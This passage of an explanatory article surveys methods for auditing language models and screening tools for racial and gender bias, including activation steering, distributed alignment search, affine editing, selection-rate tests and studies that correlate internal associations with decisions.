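The simplest such intervention is steering, which adds a multiple α of a direction d to an activation:

h′ = h + αd

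Fuentes and Mueller steered three models with the expertise direction while the models judged résumés for an IT job. In Gemma-2-2B, adding the direction raised the hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 24.8%. In Gemma-2-9B, adding it left the rate at 78.4%, but subtracting it lowered the rate to 52.7%.

In Llama-3-8B, subtracting the direction cut the hiring rate from 95.3% to 41.2%. But without steering, the candidates this model rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it hired. The model seems to have based its unsteered decisions more on other qualities, such as teamwork. A positive steering result therefore shows that a decision can respond to a direction, but is weaker evidence that the direction shaped the model's unsteered decisions.

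### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search tests more directly whether part of an activation does the job of the name. It looks for a subspace, a set of directions taken together, and requires that swapping this part between two files has the same effect as swapping their names. Nguyen and Tan applied it to race as follows:

1. Take a target file t and a source file s with a different name. Give the model t's qualifications with s's name and record its answer.
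2. Run the model on the original t, but replace the part of its activation inside a candidate subspace R with the matching part from s: h′ = P⊥h(t) + Ph(s). Here P extracts the part inside R and P⊥ extracts everything else.
3. Compare the new answer with the one from step 1, and adjust R by training until the two agree as often as possible.

The result is scored on new pairs:

interchange accuracy = pairs in which the two answers agree / all pairs

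Nguyen and Tan balanced their pairs so that the name changed the answer in about half of them. A swap with no effect would therefore score about 50%, but their best subspace in a Gemma model scored 85%. This high accuracy supports the claim that, on files like these, this part of the activation carries the name's influence on the decision. The inserted values also come from real files, so they are less likely than a large steering push to put the model in a state it would never reach on its own.

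The search only works on a model whose decisions change with the name, so Nguyen and Tan first had to find prompts that produced racial differences. In the mortgage test of Gemma, only 22 of 1,500 pairs got different answers. With so few differences, a swap that did nothing would agree with the correct answer more than 98% of the time, so the score would mean very little. The method can help trace a gap that a paired test has found, but it is poorly suited to finding a suppressed association when the test finds no gap.

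### Affine editing

Steering pushes every file in the same direction. To neutralise a signal, an auditor needs to move all files to the same point along a line while leaving the rest of each activation alone. Affine editing does this with the formula

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

where v is the activation, u is the direction scaled to length 1, and ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along u. The target b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions.

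Suppose activations have only two entries, and the averages are (9, 12) for Black-name files and (6, 8) for White-name files. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so u is (0.6, 0.8). The group averages lie at positions 15 and 10 along the direction u, and b is 12.5.

Now take one file whose activation is (10, 5) with a White name and (13, 9) with a Black name. The first is at position 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 10, and the second is at 0.6 × 13 + 0.8 × 9 = 15. The edit gives

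White name: (10, 5) − (10 − 12.5) × (0.6, 0.8) = (11.5, 7)

Black name: (13, 9) − (15 − 12.5) × (0.6, 0.8) = (11.5, 7)

The two versions are now identical, so everything the model computes from this activation will be the same for both. The edit removes the whole difference only because the name moved the activation exactly along u. If the Black-name version had been (13, 8), the edit would have produced (11.98, 6.64), and a later layer could still respond differently to the two versions.

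Ablation, a cruder method, sets the position along u to zero. In the example, it would turn (10, 5) into (4, −3), far from either group's average. Karvonen and Marks found that ablation made some models unable to give valid answers, which is one reason they chose affine editing. They calculated separate directions for race and gender, scaled each entry by how much it normally varies, and applied the edit at every layer and word position.

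If an edit makes decisions more equal, that is evidence that the information along u, or something closely tied to it, contributed to the gap. The edit might also serve as a repair, but removing a direction can widen the gap instead. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026), a study of models that make recommendations, found that removing the gender direction made the models' activations less sensitive to gender but made the recommendations for men and women differ more. Some gender information may have remained elsewhere, or the edit may have disrupted how the models produced recommendations.

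### Access and labelled data

| Method | Access needed | Labelled data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Association test | Word embeddings, or activations for single words | Four word lists |
| Probe | Activations | Many files labelled by group |
| Group means | Activations | Two sets of files, preferably matched |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations for a large body of text, or a ready-made autoencoder | None for training; group labels to pick out relevant features |
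| Steering | Ability to change activations | Whatever the chosen direction required |
| Distributed alignment search | Ability to change activations and train a subspace | Files with swapped names, and the model's own answers to them |
| Affine editing | Ability to change activations whenever the model runs | Two sets of files labelled by group |

Providers of commercial models generally let customers see only the text output, so an employer using such a model can't use any of these methods without the provider's help. Inspecting representations is therefore more practical for developers, for regulators who can demand access, and for companies that run open models themselves. They may not need real applicants' data to find a direction. Karvonen and Marks calculated their directions from invented scenarios and then applied them to real résumés.

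### Racial associations in medical notes

*Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) combines several of these methods. The researchers ran hospital discharge summaries for Black and White patients through two Gemma-2 models (2 billion and 9 billion parameters) and used ready-made autoencoders to split the activations into about 16,000 features. They then used a probe to find the features that best predicted the patient's race, which only 4.3% of the notes mentioned.

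Some feature labels were misleading in a hospital. A feature labelled as vehicle maintenance and repairs responded to heart valve replacements, so the researchers generated new labels from medical text.

In each model, the most predictive feature represented references to African Americans. It responded to the words "Black" and "African American", and in the smaller model also to conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. But it also responded to cocaine use, and the smaller model's feature responded to incarceration, gunshot wounds and altercations with the police. A paired test could have shown that race changed a particular medical decision, but it would not have revealed these associations.

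To test whether the feature could affect decisions, the researchers gave the models 500 summaries of hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Increasing the "Black" feature raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 points in the larger one. Increasing features for White patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 points in the larger one. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race as a factor, so a doctor reading it would not have known that the feature had affected the answers.

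The size of these effects is hard to interpret because the researchers chose the steering strength partly by how many "yes" answers it produced. The contrast with the White features is more informative. The "Black" feature also responds to violence and drugs, so increasing it may have changed more than the patient's apparent race.

Editing the feature helped in a simple task. The researchers asked the models to invent patients with a given condition, then asked again after setting the feature to zero. They compared the results with those from instructing the models to avoid stereotypes.

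| Condition | Black patients before | With the instruction | With the feature at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

It largely failed in tasks closer to medical practice, in which the models judged a patient's risk of one of these conditions from real notes or decided whether to give pain medication. Stating that the patient was Black instead of White significantly changed the margin between "yes" and "no" in all five combinations of task and model. This time the researchers set to zero every feature they had identified as racial, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger. This had no effect on the racial gap in three of the five cases and reduced it only slightly in the other two. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four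 cases but overcorrected in the fifth, on cocaine abuse.

These results fit Peng and colleagues' view that autoencoders are better at discovering concepts than at acting on known ones. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that when a model reads a complex note, it may spread information about race over many features and mix it with medical concepts. Removing all of those features might close the gap, but could also remove information the model needs to judge the patient's condition.

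## The case for measuring outcomes among real applicants

A model can give the same answer to both versions of every name-swapped application and still reject one group more often, because real applicants differ in more than their names. Supporters of a third approach therefore want employers and lenders to measure how many applicants from each group pass screening. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that under civil rights law, the test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows also warns that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain.

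The difference between two groups' selection rates has two parts. Write w(x) for the share of a group's applicants who submit file x, and D(x, g) for the decision on that file under group signal g. Then

White rate − Black rate = Σ w_White(x) × [D(x, White) − D(x, Black)] + Σ [w_White(x) − w_Black(x)] × D(x, Black)

The first sum is the decision gap, measured on White applicants' files. The second sum comes from differences between the files the two groups submit. A paired test holds the file fixed, so it can't detect the second sum.

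For the lender that ignores names and approves everyone with a credit score above 700, the first sum is zero, so the entire 20-point difference comes from the applicants' credit scores. Whether that is unfair depends largely on how well the score predicts who will repay.

### The four-fifths rule

The 80% threshold for comparing selection rates, known as the four-fifths rule, comes from the EEOC's 1978 guidelines on employee selection (EEOC, 2024). If a group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate, this generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

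The rule has exceptions. A smaller difference can count if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged a group from applying. A larger difference may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has brought in an unusual set of applicants.

Auditors often check significance with a z-test. For selection rates s₁ and s₂ among n₁ and n₂ applicants, with p as the rate for both groups together,

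z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

and a value of at least 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. If an employer selects 180 of 300 White applicants and 13 of 30 Black applicants, the ratio is 0.72 but z is only 1.77. The gap breaches the four-fifths threshold, yet chance could plausibly have produced it.

The EEOC plans to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines, and its agenda projected final action in November 2026, according to the National Law Review. The Justice Department has concluded that the guidelines violate the Constitution. Employers and researchers could still use the calculation, whatever its legal standing.

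### Which decisions to combine

The guidelines look at the selection process for a job. A company that screens applicants for many employers might instead pool all its decisions, which can hide large gaps. In this invented example, one model screens for two jobs:

| Job | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Lower rate / higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 280 of 400 (70%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 0.71 |
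| Finance | 200 of 400 (50%) | 280 of 400 (70%) | 0.71 |
| Both | 480 of 800 (60%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 1.00 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule, with a z of 5.8, but the pooled rates are identical.

### Four million applications through one vendor

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied real decisions by the vendor pymetrics. The records covered 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, between December 2018 and December 2022.

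The tool scored how applicants played games and was not a language model. Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The classifier then scored applicants from 0 to 1 and recommended those above 0.5, who made up on average 58% of the applicants for a position. The researchers believe employers usually rejected the rest without a person considering them.

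With all positions pooled, the classifiers recommended Black applicants 90% as often as White ones, well above the four-fifths threshold. The company's researchers had earlier reported a similar result. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, leaving out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race, and corrected for the number of tests.

| Group | Pooled recommendation rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact on the group |
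|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) |

Without the correction, 136 positions would show adverse impact on Black applicants. The corrected tests found adverse impact on women in 17 positions and on men in one.

The 82 positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. If the classifiers had recommended Black applicants there as often as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward. The same calculation for Asian applicants gives 29,320.

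Dilution seems to explain the pooled result better than opposite gaps between jobs do. In the 82 positions, Black applicants missed out on about 29 recommendations per 100 applications. Spread over all their applications, the same loss comes to about 7 per 100, too little to breach the four-fifths rule. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) instead explains the result with an example of opposite gaps in warehouse and finance jobs, but only four positions had adverse impact on White applicants, so large opposite gaps were rare.

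The data also showed how often one person was rejected for every position they applied for. Of the applicants who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation, and of those who applied for ten, 4% got none. If every application had an independent 41.8% chance of rejection, the average in the data, these figures would be roughly 3% and 0.02%. The researchers still found more repeated rejection than chance would produce after allowing for different rejection rates between positions. One reason is that pymetrics reused a person's game results for up to 330 days.

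The researchers found no such excess when they reanalysed the résumé experiment by Kline and colleagues, and they suggest that reliance on a single vendor may explain the difference. The comparison is imperfect because Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in lasting ways, so some would be rejected repeatedly even by employers who judged them independently.

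### How proxies arise

The pymetrics classifiers never received an applicant's name, race or sex. In Smith's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with the researchers, Bana guesses that some ways of playing the games act as proxies for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having players pop balloons, and Bana notes that someone at the poverty line may approach risk differently from someone who has never missed a meal. Bana also suspects that the current employees used to train the classifiers were not very diverse.

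An invented example shows how these two things could combine. Suppose 80% of a firm's employees and 50% of the people in the database belong to group A. A cautious style of play occurs in 60% of group A and 40% of everyone else, and is unrelated to job performance. It will occur in 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56% of the employees, but in only 50% of the database. A classifier trained to recognise employees will score cautious players higher, so it will recommend members of group A more often, even though it has no information about who belongs to the group.

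Proxies can also survive in text after an employer removes names. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, combined each of 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company with 40 names, half male and half female, half German and half Turkish. They had several language models write a résumé for every combination, for a total of 1,200 per model. Each profile's qualifications stayed the same under every name.

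The researchers then removed the names and personal details and neutralised gendered job titles, for example by changing *Beraterin*, a female consultant, to *Berater*. They trained a simple classifier on the remaining words and tested it on résumés from profiles it had not seen, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Model that wrote the résumés | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on ethnicity |
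|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 52.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 67.0% | 50.0% |

The clearest sign of gender was the word *Fachkraft*, a neutral term for a skilled worker, which all three models used more for people with female names. GPT-4o-mini used *Fachmann* or *Fachfrau*, the gendered words for a specialist, more often for people with male names. The researchers had merged those two words into one neutral form, but the choice between that form and *Fachkraft* still indicated gender.

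The result for ethnicity is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. The classifier used only single words, and the profiles listed the same languages and experience for applicants with Turkish names as for those with German names, whereas real applicants' backgrounds would differ more. Leininger and colleagues cite work by Tan and colleagues in which language models still treated applicants unequally because of subtle cultural markers in anonymised résumés.

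The gender result is also narrow, because language models wrote these résumés and the study measured a signal that the writing tool added. That signal matters mainly because many applicants now use such tools. Leininger and colleagues describe recoverable gender as a precondition for bias, but they did not test whether any employer's system would use it.

### What selection rates leave open

A gap in selection rates doesn't show what caused it. For any of the 82 positions, the classifier may have rewarded an irrelevant style of play, or the applicants may have differed in abilities the job requires. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well applicants would have done the work, and they couldn't tell whether a less discriminatory screening method would have served the employers equally well. Their findings would therefore justify an investigation, but they don't establish that an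 employer broke the law.

To investigate the cause, Bana recommends that an employer let a random subset of applicants past the screen and see how they fare. If those the model would have rejected do as well as those it recommended, the screen is not measuring what the job requires. The drawback is that the employer has to interview, and perhaps hire, people it expects to do badly.

Comparing selection rates across groups also requires knowing each applicant's group. About 60% of the people in the pymetrics data had not stated their race. The researchers expect that this made them undercount adverse impact, since many positions had too few applicants of known race to test. But if applicants who state their race perform differently from those who don't, the measured gaps could be too large or too small.

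Such data may become scarcer in the United States. The guidelines that the EEOC plans to rescind ask employers to keep records of how their selection procedures affect each group. The EEOC (2026) has also proposed ending the reports in which larger employers state the race and sex of their workforce. Those reports cover employees, so employers could still ask applicants for their race and sex, but outsiders would know less about the makeup of the workforces a model might learn from.

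The most serious drawback of measuring outcomes among real applicants is delay. Black applicants made up 3.6% of the people in the pymetrics data, so a typical position would need about 840 applications to include 30 from Black applicants. By the time an auditor could calculate a useful rate, the tool would already have screened out many people.

An employer can avoid some of this delay by running a new model on past applicants before it affects anyone. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics do something similar to see how 939 past applicants would have fared with 495 of its models. Every applicant would have received a recommendation from at least 52 of them. A trial like this would reveal differences in selection rates between groups early, provided the employer has group labels and future applicants resemble past ones.

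### What the other tests could have caught

A name-swapping test could not have found the gaps at pymetrics, because the classifiers did not take names as input. A tester could have changed one measure of play, such as risk-taking, and held the others fixed to see which behaviour raised a classifier's score. But only data from real players could show which groups fared worse.

If a model that reads résumés reacts to the name itself, a paired test can find a gap before anyone applies. It can also test a proxy that someone has already identified. For instance, a tester could submit the same German résumé with *Fachkraft* and with *Fachmann* and compare the scores. But when a gap comes from many small differences in wording and experience, the effect of each change might be too small to detect.

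A representation audit could help find candidates for such tests. Auditors could train a probe to predict race from the gameplay data, or gender from a language model's activations, as Leininger and colleagues did with words. They would also need group labels, and they could not learn from a successful probe how many applicants the model rejects because of that information.

Inspection had given some reassurance about pymetrics. In a study the company funded, outside researchers examined seven of its models and found that pymetrics had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Those seven may not be among the models that later produced gaps, but a constraint that holds for the people in the training data can also fail when different people apply.

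## Whether associations inside a model predict its decisions

If an association score or a probe could predict a model's decisions, an employer could measure the model's associations once instead of running a new paired test for every job and prompt. Researchers have tested for this link by measuring associations and outcomes in many models and checking whether the two are correlated. Their results range from no correlation to a very strong one.

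### Large shifts without effects, and the reverse

Let m be the margin between a model's scores for "approve" and "deny", and let Δh be the change in an activation when the name on a file changes. If the change is small, its effect on the margin is approximately

Δm ≈ g · Δh = ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖ × cos θ

Here each entry of g is the amount the margin would rise if the matching entry of the activation rose by one unit, and θ is the angle between g and Δh. After the last layer, g is essentially the difference between the stored lists for the two answers, but in a middle layer it also reflects everything the later layers do with the activation.

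An audit that measures only how far a name moves the activation learns ‖Δh‖ and nothing about the other two factors. Two invented cases with two-entry activations show how much that can matter:

Large shift: (0.03, 0.04) · (40, −30) = 1.2 − 1.2 = 0

Small shift: (0.9, 1.2) · (−0.6, −0.8) = −0.54 − 0.96 = −1.5

In the first case, the name moves the activation 50 units, but at a right angle to g, so the margin stays the same. In the second, the name moves the activation only 1 unit but lowers the margin by 1.5. The model would now deny an applicant whose margin had been 1 but still approve one whose margin had been 4. The decision gap therefore also depends on how many applicants are close to the cut-off.

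Association scores measure movement along a direction the auditor has chosen, such as competence, so they can miss other changes that affect the decision. Suppose competence is the direction a = (1, 0), a name moves the activation by Δh = (−3, 4), and g is (1, 0.75). The name lowers competence by 3 units, which alone would lower the margin by 3 and hurt the applicant. But the name also moves the activation 4 units along a second dimension that the model rewards, which raises the margin by 3, so g · Δh = −3 + 3 = 0. Fuentes and Mueller's hiring result, in which internal signals differed but hiring rates were similar, could arise this way.

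The sensitivity g also varies between files and prompts, so even a strong association can have effects that cancel out on average. New instructions could change g without changing the association much.

Correlation studies compare models to test whether those with stronger associations also have more biased outcomes. This pattern is likely only if the models don't differ too much in sensitivity. The usual statistic is the correlation coefficient r, which runs from −1 to 1. Its square, r², is the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line fit on the other explains.

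### From word embeddings to language models

By 2020, much of the research on bias in language technology concerned word embeddings, and researchers often treated a lower association score as progress. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) knew of no study confirming that a lower score made applications fairer, so they tested that assumption in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*.

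The study used two common kinds of embedding, word2vec and fastText, in systems that work out which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to and in systems that detect hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. For the pronoun task, it compared performance on sentences that fit occupational stereotypes with performance on sentences that contradict them. For hate speech, it compared performance on tweets aimed at different groups.

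The researchers made some embeddings less biased than the original and others more biased, either by removing selected sentences from the training text or by moving the vectors of chosen words closer together or further apart. After each change, they remeasured the association score, retrained the task system and measured its bias.

Across hundreds of trained models, the researchers found no correlation that held for every task, language and method. The clearest link was in the pronoun task, where word2vec showed a moderate positive correlation, but fastText showed none. In English hate speech detection, the direction of the correlation depended on how the researchers had altered the embeddings. As the association score rose, the gap in recall (the share of hateful tweets the system caught) tended to widen if they had moved the vectors and narrow if they had changed the training text. In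 Spanish, gender associations had no positive correlation with bias in any condition.

This is good evidence against using one standard association score to predict bias across all applications. It is weaker evidence that associations don't matter, because a test about mathematics and art may measure the wrong associations for a system that detects hate speech.

Cao and colleagues extended the question from word embeddings to 19 language models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. They tested whether greater variation between groups in association scores went with greater variation between groups in toxicity or sentiment in practical tasks. The 24 correlations ranged from −0.58 to 0.73, and only a few were significantly positive.

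With so few models, the study could easily have missed a moderate link. A correlation across 19 models must reach about 0.46 to be significant at the 5% level. Seven of the models were unsuitable for the tasks that involved writing text, which left 12 for those tasks and raised the threshold to about 0.58.

Association scores are also unreliable. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) examined the short template sentences that researchers use to obtain an activation for a word, such as "This is the ___" or "The ___ is here". These templates are supposed to add no meaning of their own, so they should all give similar scores. But with BERT's activation for the whole sentence, scores from different templates often correlated weakly or even negatively. The activation for the word itself gave more consistent results.

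An unreliable score limits any correlation with decisions. A standard formula in psychological testing is

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the association score × reliability of the decision measure)

where reliability is the correlation between two measurements of the same thing. If two templates give scores that correlate at 0.3, even a perfect link with a perfectly measured decision gap would show up as only √0.3, or 0.55.

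Delobelle and colleagues also trained five models to predict occupations from biographies and compared the models' gender gaps with several association scores. One score, which used the activation of the word of interest, correlated strongly with the gaps, while others correlated much more weakly. Five models are too few to establish which score is best, since a correlation would have to reach about 0.88 to be significant.

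### Measuring the same bias twice

Later studies suggest that some of the missing correlations were due to mismatched measures. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) re-examined the RoBERTa occupation classifiers that Orgad and colleagues had trained on differently balanced biographies. They compared how easily a probe could extract gender from the activations with how much the meaning of a predicted occupation differed between men and women. The two measures had an r² of 0.567 when the probe used activations from the biographies, but 0.025 when it used activations from sentences written for the pronoun task, although the classifiers and their predictions were the same.

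In the formula's terms, the second probe measured a Δh that played no part in the decision. A model may represent gender differently in a short sentence about a physician and a secretary than in a biography.

The data used to measure outcomes can matter just as much. Orgad and Belinkov measured the gender gap in precision, the share of people assigned to an occupation who really belong to it. On the original test set, this gap tended to rise with the share of women in an occupation (r = 0.71). On two test sets with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, r was −0.80 and −0.89. Two auditors using different test sets could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the direction of a model's bias.

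Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the words in earlier association tests did not match the tasks. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had used association tests about school subjects, careers and family to predict errors about occupations. Katô and Miyao instead built their association test from the occupations and pronouns in the pronoun task. For the hate-speech task, they drew words from the hate-speech data. Cao and colleagues had tried something similar with language models, replacing pleasant and unpleasant words with toxic and non-toxic ones.

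| Study | Outcome | Correlation before matching | Correlation after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Toxicity of generated text, by gender | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| Cao and colleagues | Errors in detecting toxic comments, by gender | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Katô and Miyao | Errors in the pronoun task | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Katô and Miyao | Errors in detecting hate speech, by gender or race | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.23 to 0.33 |

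Matching the words may not fully explain the striking improvement in the pronoun task, because Katô and Miyao also used the matched words, along with similar ones, to make some embeddings more biased and others less so. This pushed occupations towards or away from male and female words, which should affect both measures. Using the standard lists mostly changed links between gender and subjects such as mathematics, on which the pronoun task hardly depends. The result shows that the association score tracks errors when embeddings differ mainly in their occupational stereotypes, but commercial language models differ in many other ways.

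Even in the pronoun task, where the correlation was good, the association score was not a safe substitute for testing. Katô and Miyao found that an embedding with a score of zero could still have a performance gap of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Matching helped little in hate speech detection. Katô and Miyao suggest that this is because a hateful word doesn't necessarily make a tweet hateful, so the system has to consider the rest of the text. The pronoun task is much closer to the association test, since both depend on how strongly an occupation is linked to a gender. Hiring is probably more like hate speech detection, because the model has to combine many facts from a résumé.

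Research on newer models has the same comparability problem. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) attributes some of the conflicting findings to different metrics for associations and outcomes. It instead scores each occupation on one scale, from female-leaning to male-leaning, before and after the model is adapted to a task, and correlates the two sets of scores. This shows whether particular stereotypes persist, which a single total for the whole model would hide.

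How a model is adapted to a task may matter too. In its review of earlier work, *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes weak or negligible correlations after fine-tuning (further training on a task) and stronger ones when researchers adapted models with prompts. One possible reason is that fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and so changes how much an existing association affects its answers. A prompt can also change that effect, but it doesn't change the weights. The review also notes that most of the studies with stronger correlations involved generating text, not making structured decisions about people.

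### Probe scores that can't rank models

A probe's accuracy can also fail to predict decisions simply because it is nearly perfect for every model. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, studied six models with public weights and four kinds of bias. They scored probes by AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random text from one group above a random text from the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When every text contained an explicit sign of group membership, as in a name-swapping test, the AUC was close to 1 throughout.

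Real text is often less explicit. Hai and Li assume that a fraction α of texts contain a sign of group membership and that the rest contain no information about it. If s is the distance between the two groups' activations, relative to the spread within each group, the best possible AUC is

AUC = α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

The three terms cover pairs in which both texts contain a sign, only one does, or neither does. Φ(z) is again the share of a standard bell curve below z.

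The measured values of s ranged from about 8 to 40. If every text contains a sign, both ends of that range give an AUC of almost exactly 1. If 30% do, the AUC is 0.754 for an s of 8 and 0.755 for an s of 40. The AUC therefore depends almost entirely on how many texts contain a sign, even though one model separates the groups five times as widely as the other. Because it barely varies between models, it can't predict which of them will discriminate. Reporting s would preserve the differences between models, though a wide separation can still be irrelevant to the decision.

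When few texts contain a sign and s is small, a probe may instead find nothing because the sample is too small. According to Hai and Li's approximation, if s is 2 and one text in ten contains a sign, an auditor needs about 650 texts for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level. This could matter for an employer that removes names from résumés, since only some of the résumés will still contain clues to the applicant's group. If a probe found nothing in 100 résumés without names, that would be weak evidence that the model can't tell the groups apart.

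### Associations elicited by prompts

Without access to a commercial model's activations, researchers can still ask the model for its associations. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted the Implicit Association Test into a prompt. The model gets a list of words and has to write one of two names or group labels beside each. With the names Julia and Ben and words about weddings and offices, the score is

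association = share of Julia's words about weddings + share of Ben's words about offices − 1

If the model gives each of two names seven words, and five of each name's words fit the stereotype, the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. A complete match with the stereotype scores 1, and no association scores 0.

The researchers also asked the models to assign different roles to two people. For example, the model wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, then suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. Across eight models and 21 stereotypes, they found significant bias in 19 of the association tests and in 19 of the decision tests.

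Researchers had GPT-4 do an association task and a decision task in one prompt to test whether its associations predicted its decisions. Each one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a stereotypical decision by about 2.68. If the chance of such a decision is 50% with no association, it would be about 73% with a complete association. The strength of the link varied across race, gender, religion and health.

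Bai and colleagues compared this with associations in word embeddings, which predicted the decisions less well. The two association scores correlated at 0.36 across individual prompts and at 0.72 after averaging the prompts for each stereotype, as expected if single prompts give noisy scores. But the researchers had no access to GPT-4's activations, so they used two separate OpenAI embedding models. Those models may have learned different associations, so their poorer predictions are not good evidence about GPT-4's activations.

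The researchers could look inside Llama 3 8B because it is an open model. Its prompted and internal scores agreed when averaged but not for individual prompts, and the prompted scores again predicted decisions better.

Two features of the design probably strengthened the link between prompted associations and decisions. GPT-4 wrote down its word associations before it made the decision, so they were part of the text from which it computed its answer. The decisions also closely resembled the association test, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. Sorting people into a wedding workshop and a management workshop is similar to sorting words about weddings and offices.

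GPT-4's answers were less biased when it assessed one person at a time with a yes or no, a decision less similar to the word test. It agreed 91% of the time that a female student should study science, and 100% of the time that she should study humanities. Most paired tests of hiring use separate judgements like these, so a strong score on the word test doesn't imply a comparably large gap in decisions.

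### Chilean surnames

Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested models' status associations and decisions separately. The study used ten elite and ten common surnames to suggest social class in Chile. It also included ten rare surnames with no known class meaning to check whether models were reacting to status or only to unfamiliar names.

To measure associations, the study asked eight models to divide 100 points among possible types of university and secondary school for a person with a given surname. To measure decisions, it gave the models 192 invented profiles for university selection, hiring, research fellowships and legal aid. Each profile appeared with an elite surname and with a common one, so this part was an ordinary paired test. The table shows how many more points the models gave to high-status schools and universities for elite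 surnames than for common ones, and how the surname affected decision scores.

| Model | Extra high-status points | Effect on decision (standard deviations) | Equivalent to zero within 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.10 | 0.000 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.60 | 0.002 | Yes |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.75 | −0.002 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.80 | −0.049 | No |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.85 | 0.031 | Yes |
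| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −0.021 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.00 | 0.095 | No |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.00 | −0.034 | No |

The association was significant in every model except GPT-5.4 Nano. Elite surnames also received more high-status points than rare ones in all eight models, so unfamiliarity can't explain the results. Five models passed an equivalence test for decisions, and the two GPT models did not because their estimates were too imprecise. Llama 4 Maverick's decisions slightly favored elite surnames (p = 0.04), although its association was one of the weakest.

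Gemini and Claude both strongly associated elite surnames with prestigious schools, yet the surname had almost no average effect on their decisions about these profiles. A strong association is therefore not enough to produce a gap in decisions.

The correlation across the eight models was 0.201, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.59 to 0.79, so the data are consistent with a strong positive link, no link or a fairly strong negative one. The estimate also depends on the scale. Abdullah X calculated it from raw score points, and using the standardised effects in the table instead changes it to about −0.19. Most of the decision effects were close to zero, so there was little real variation for associations to predict.

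A finer comparison matched ten pairs of surnames within each of the eight models and found a correlation of 0.065 across the 80 data points. This is more informative, but the points are not independent because they share models and surnames.

This study measured associations from the models' answers, not their activations, so it can't show whether internal representations predict decisions. The answers also depended on whether a model could decline to guess someone's status from a surname. With that option, four of the eight models always declined. One of them, GPT-5.4 Mini, gave elite surnames 40.80 extra points when it had to answer. An audit that let models decline would have found no association in GPT-5.4 Mini.

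The decision task may also have given surnames little chance to affect the outcome. Each profile contained four kinds of relevant evidence, and the main prompts specified how to weigh them. A smaller set of prompts left out the weights, but still no difference between elite and common surnames was significant after correction for multiple tests. Abdullah X had planned to repeat some runs and try an English version, but cancelled both after spending $7.10, 35 cents over the study's limit.

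### Measurement choices that favour agreement

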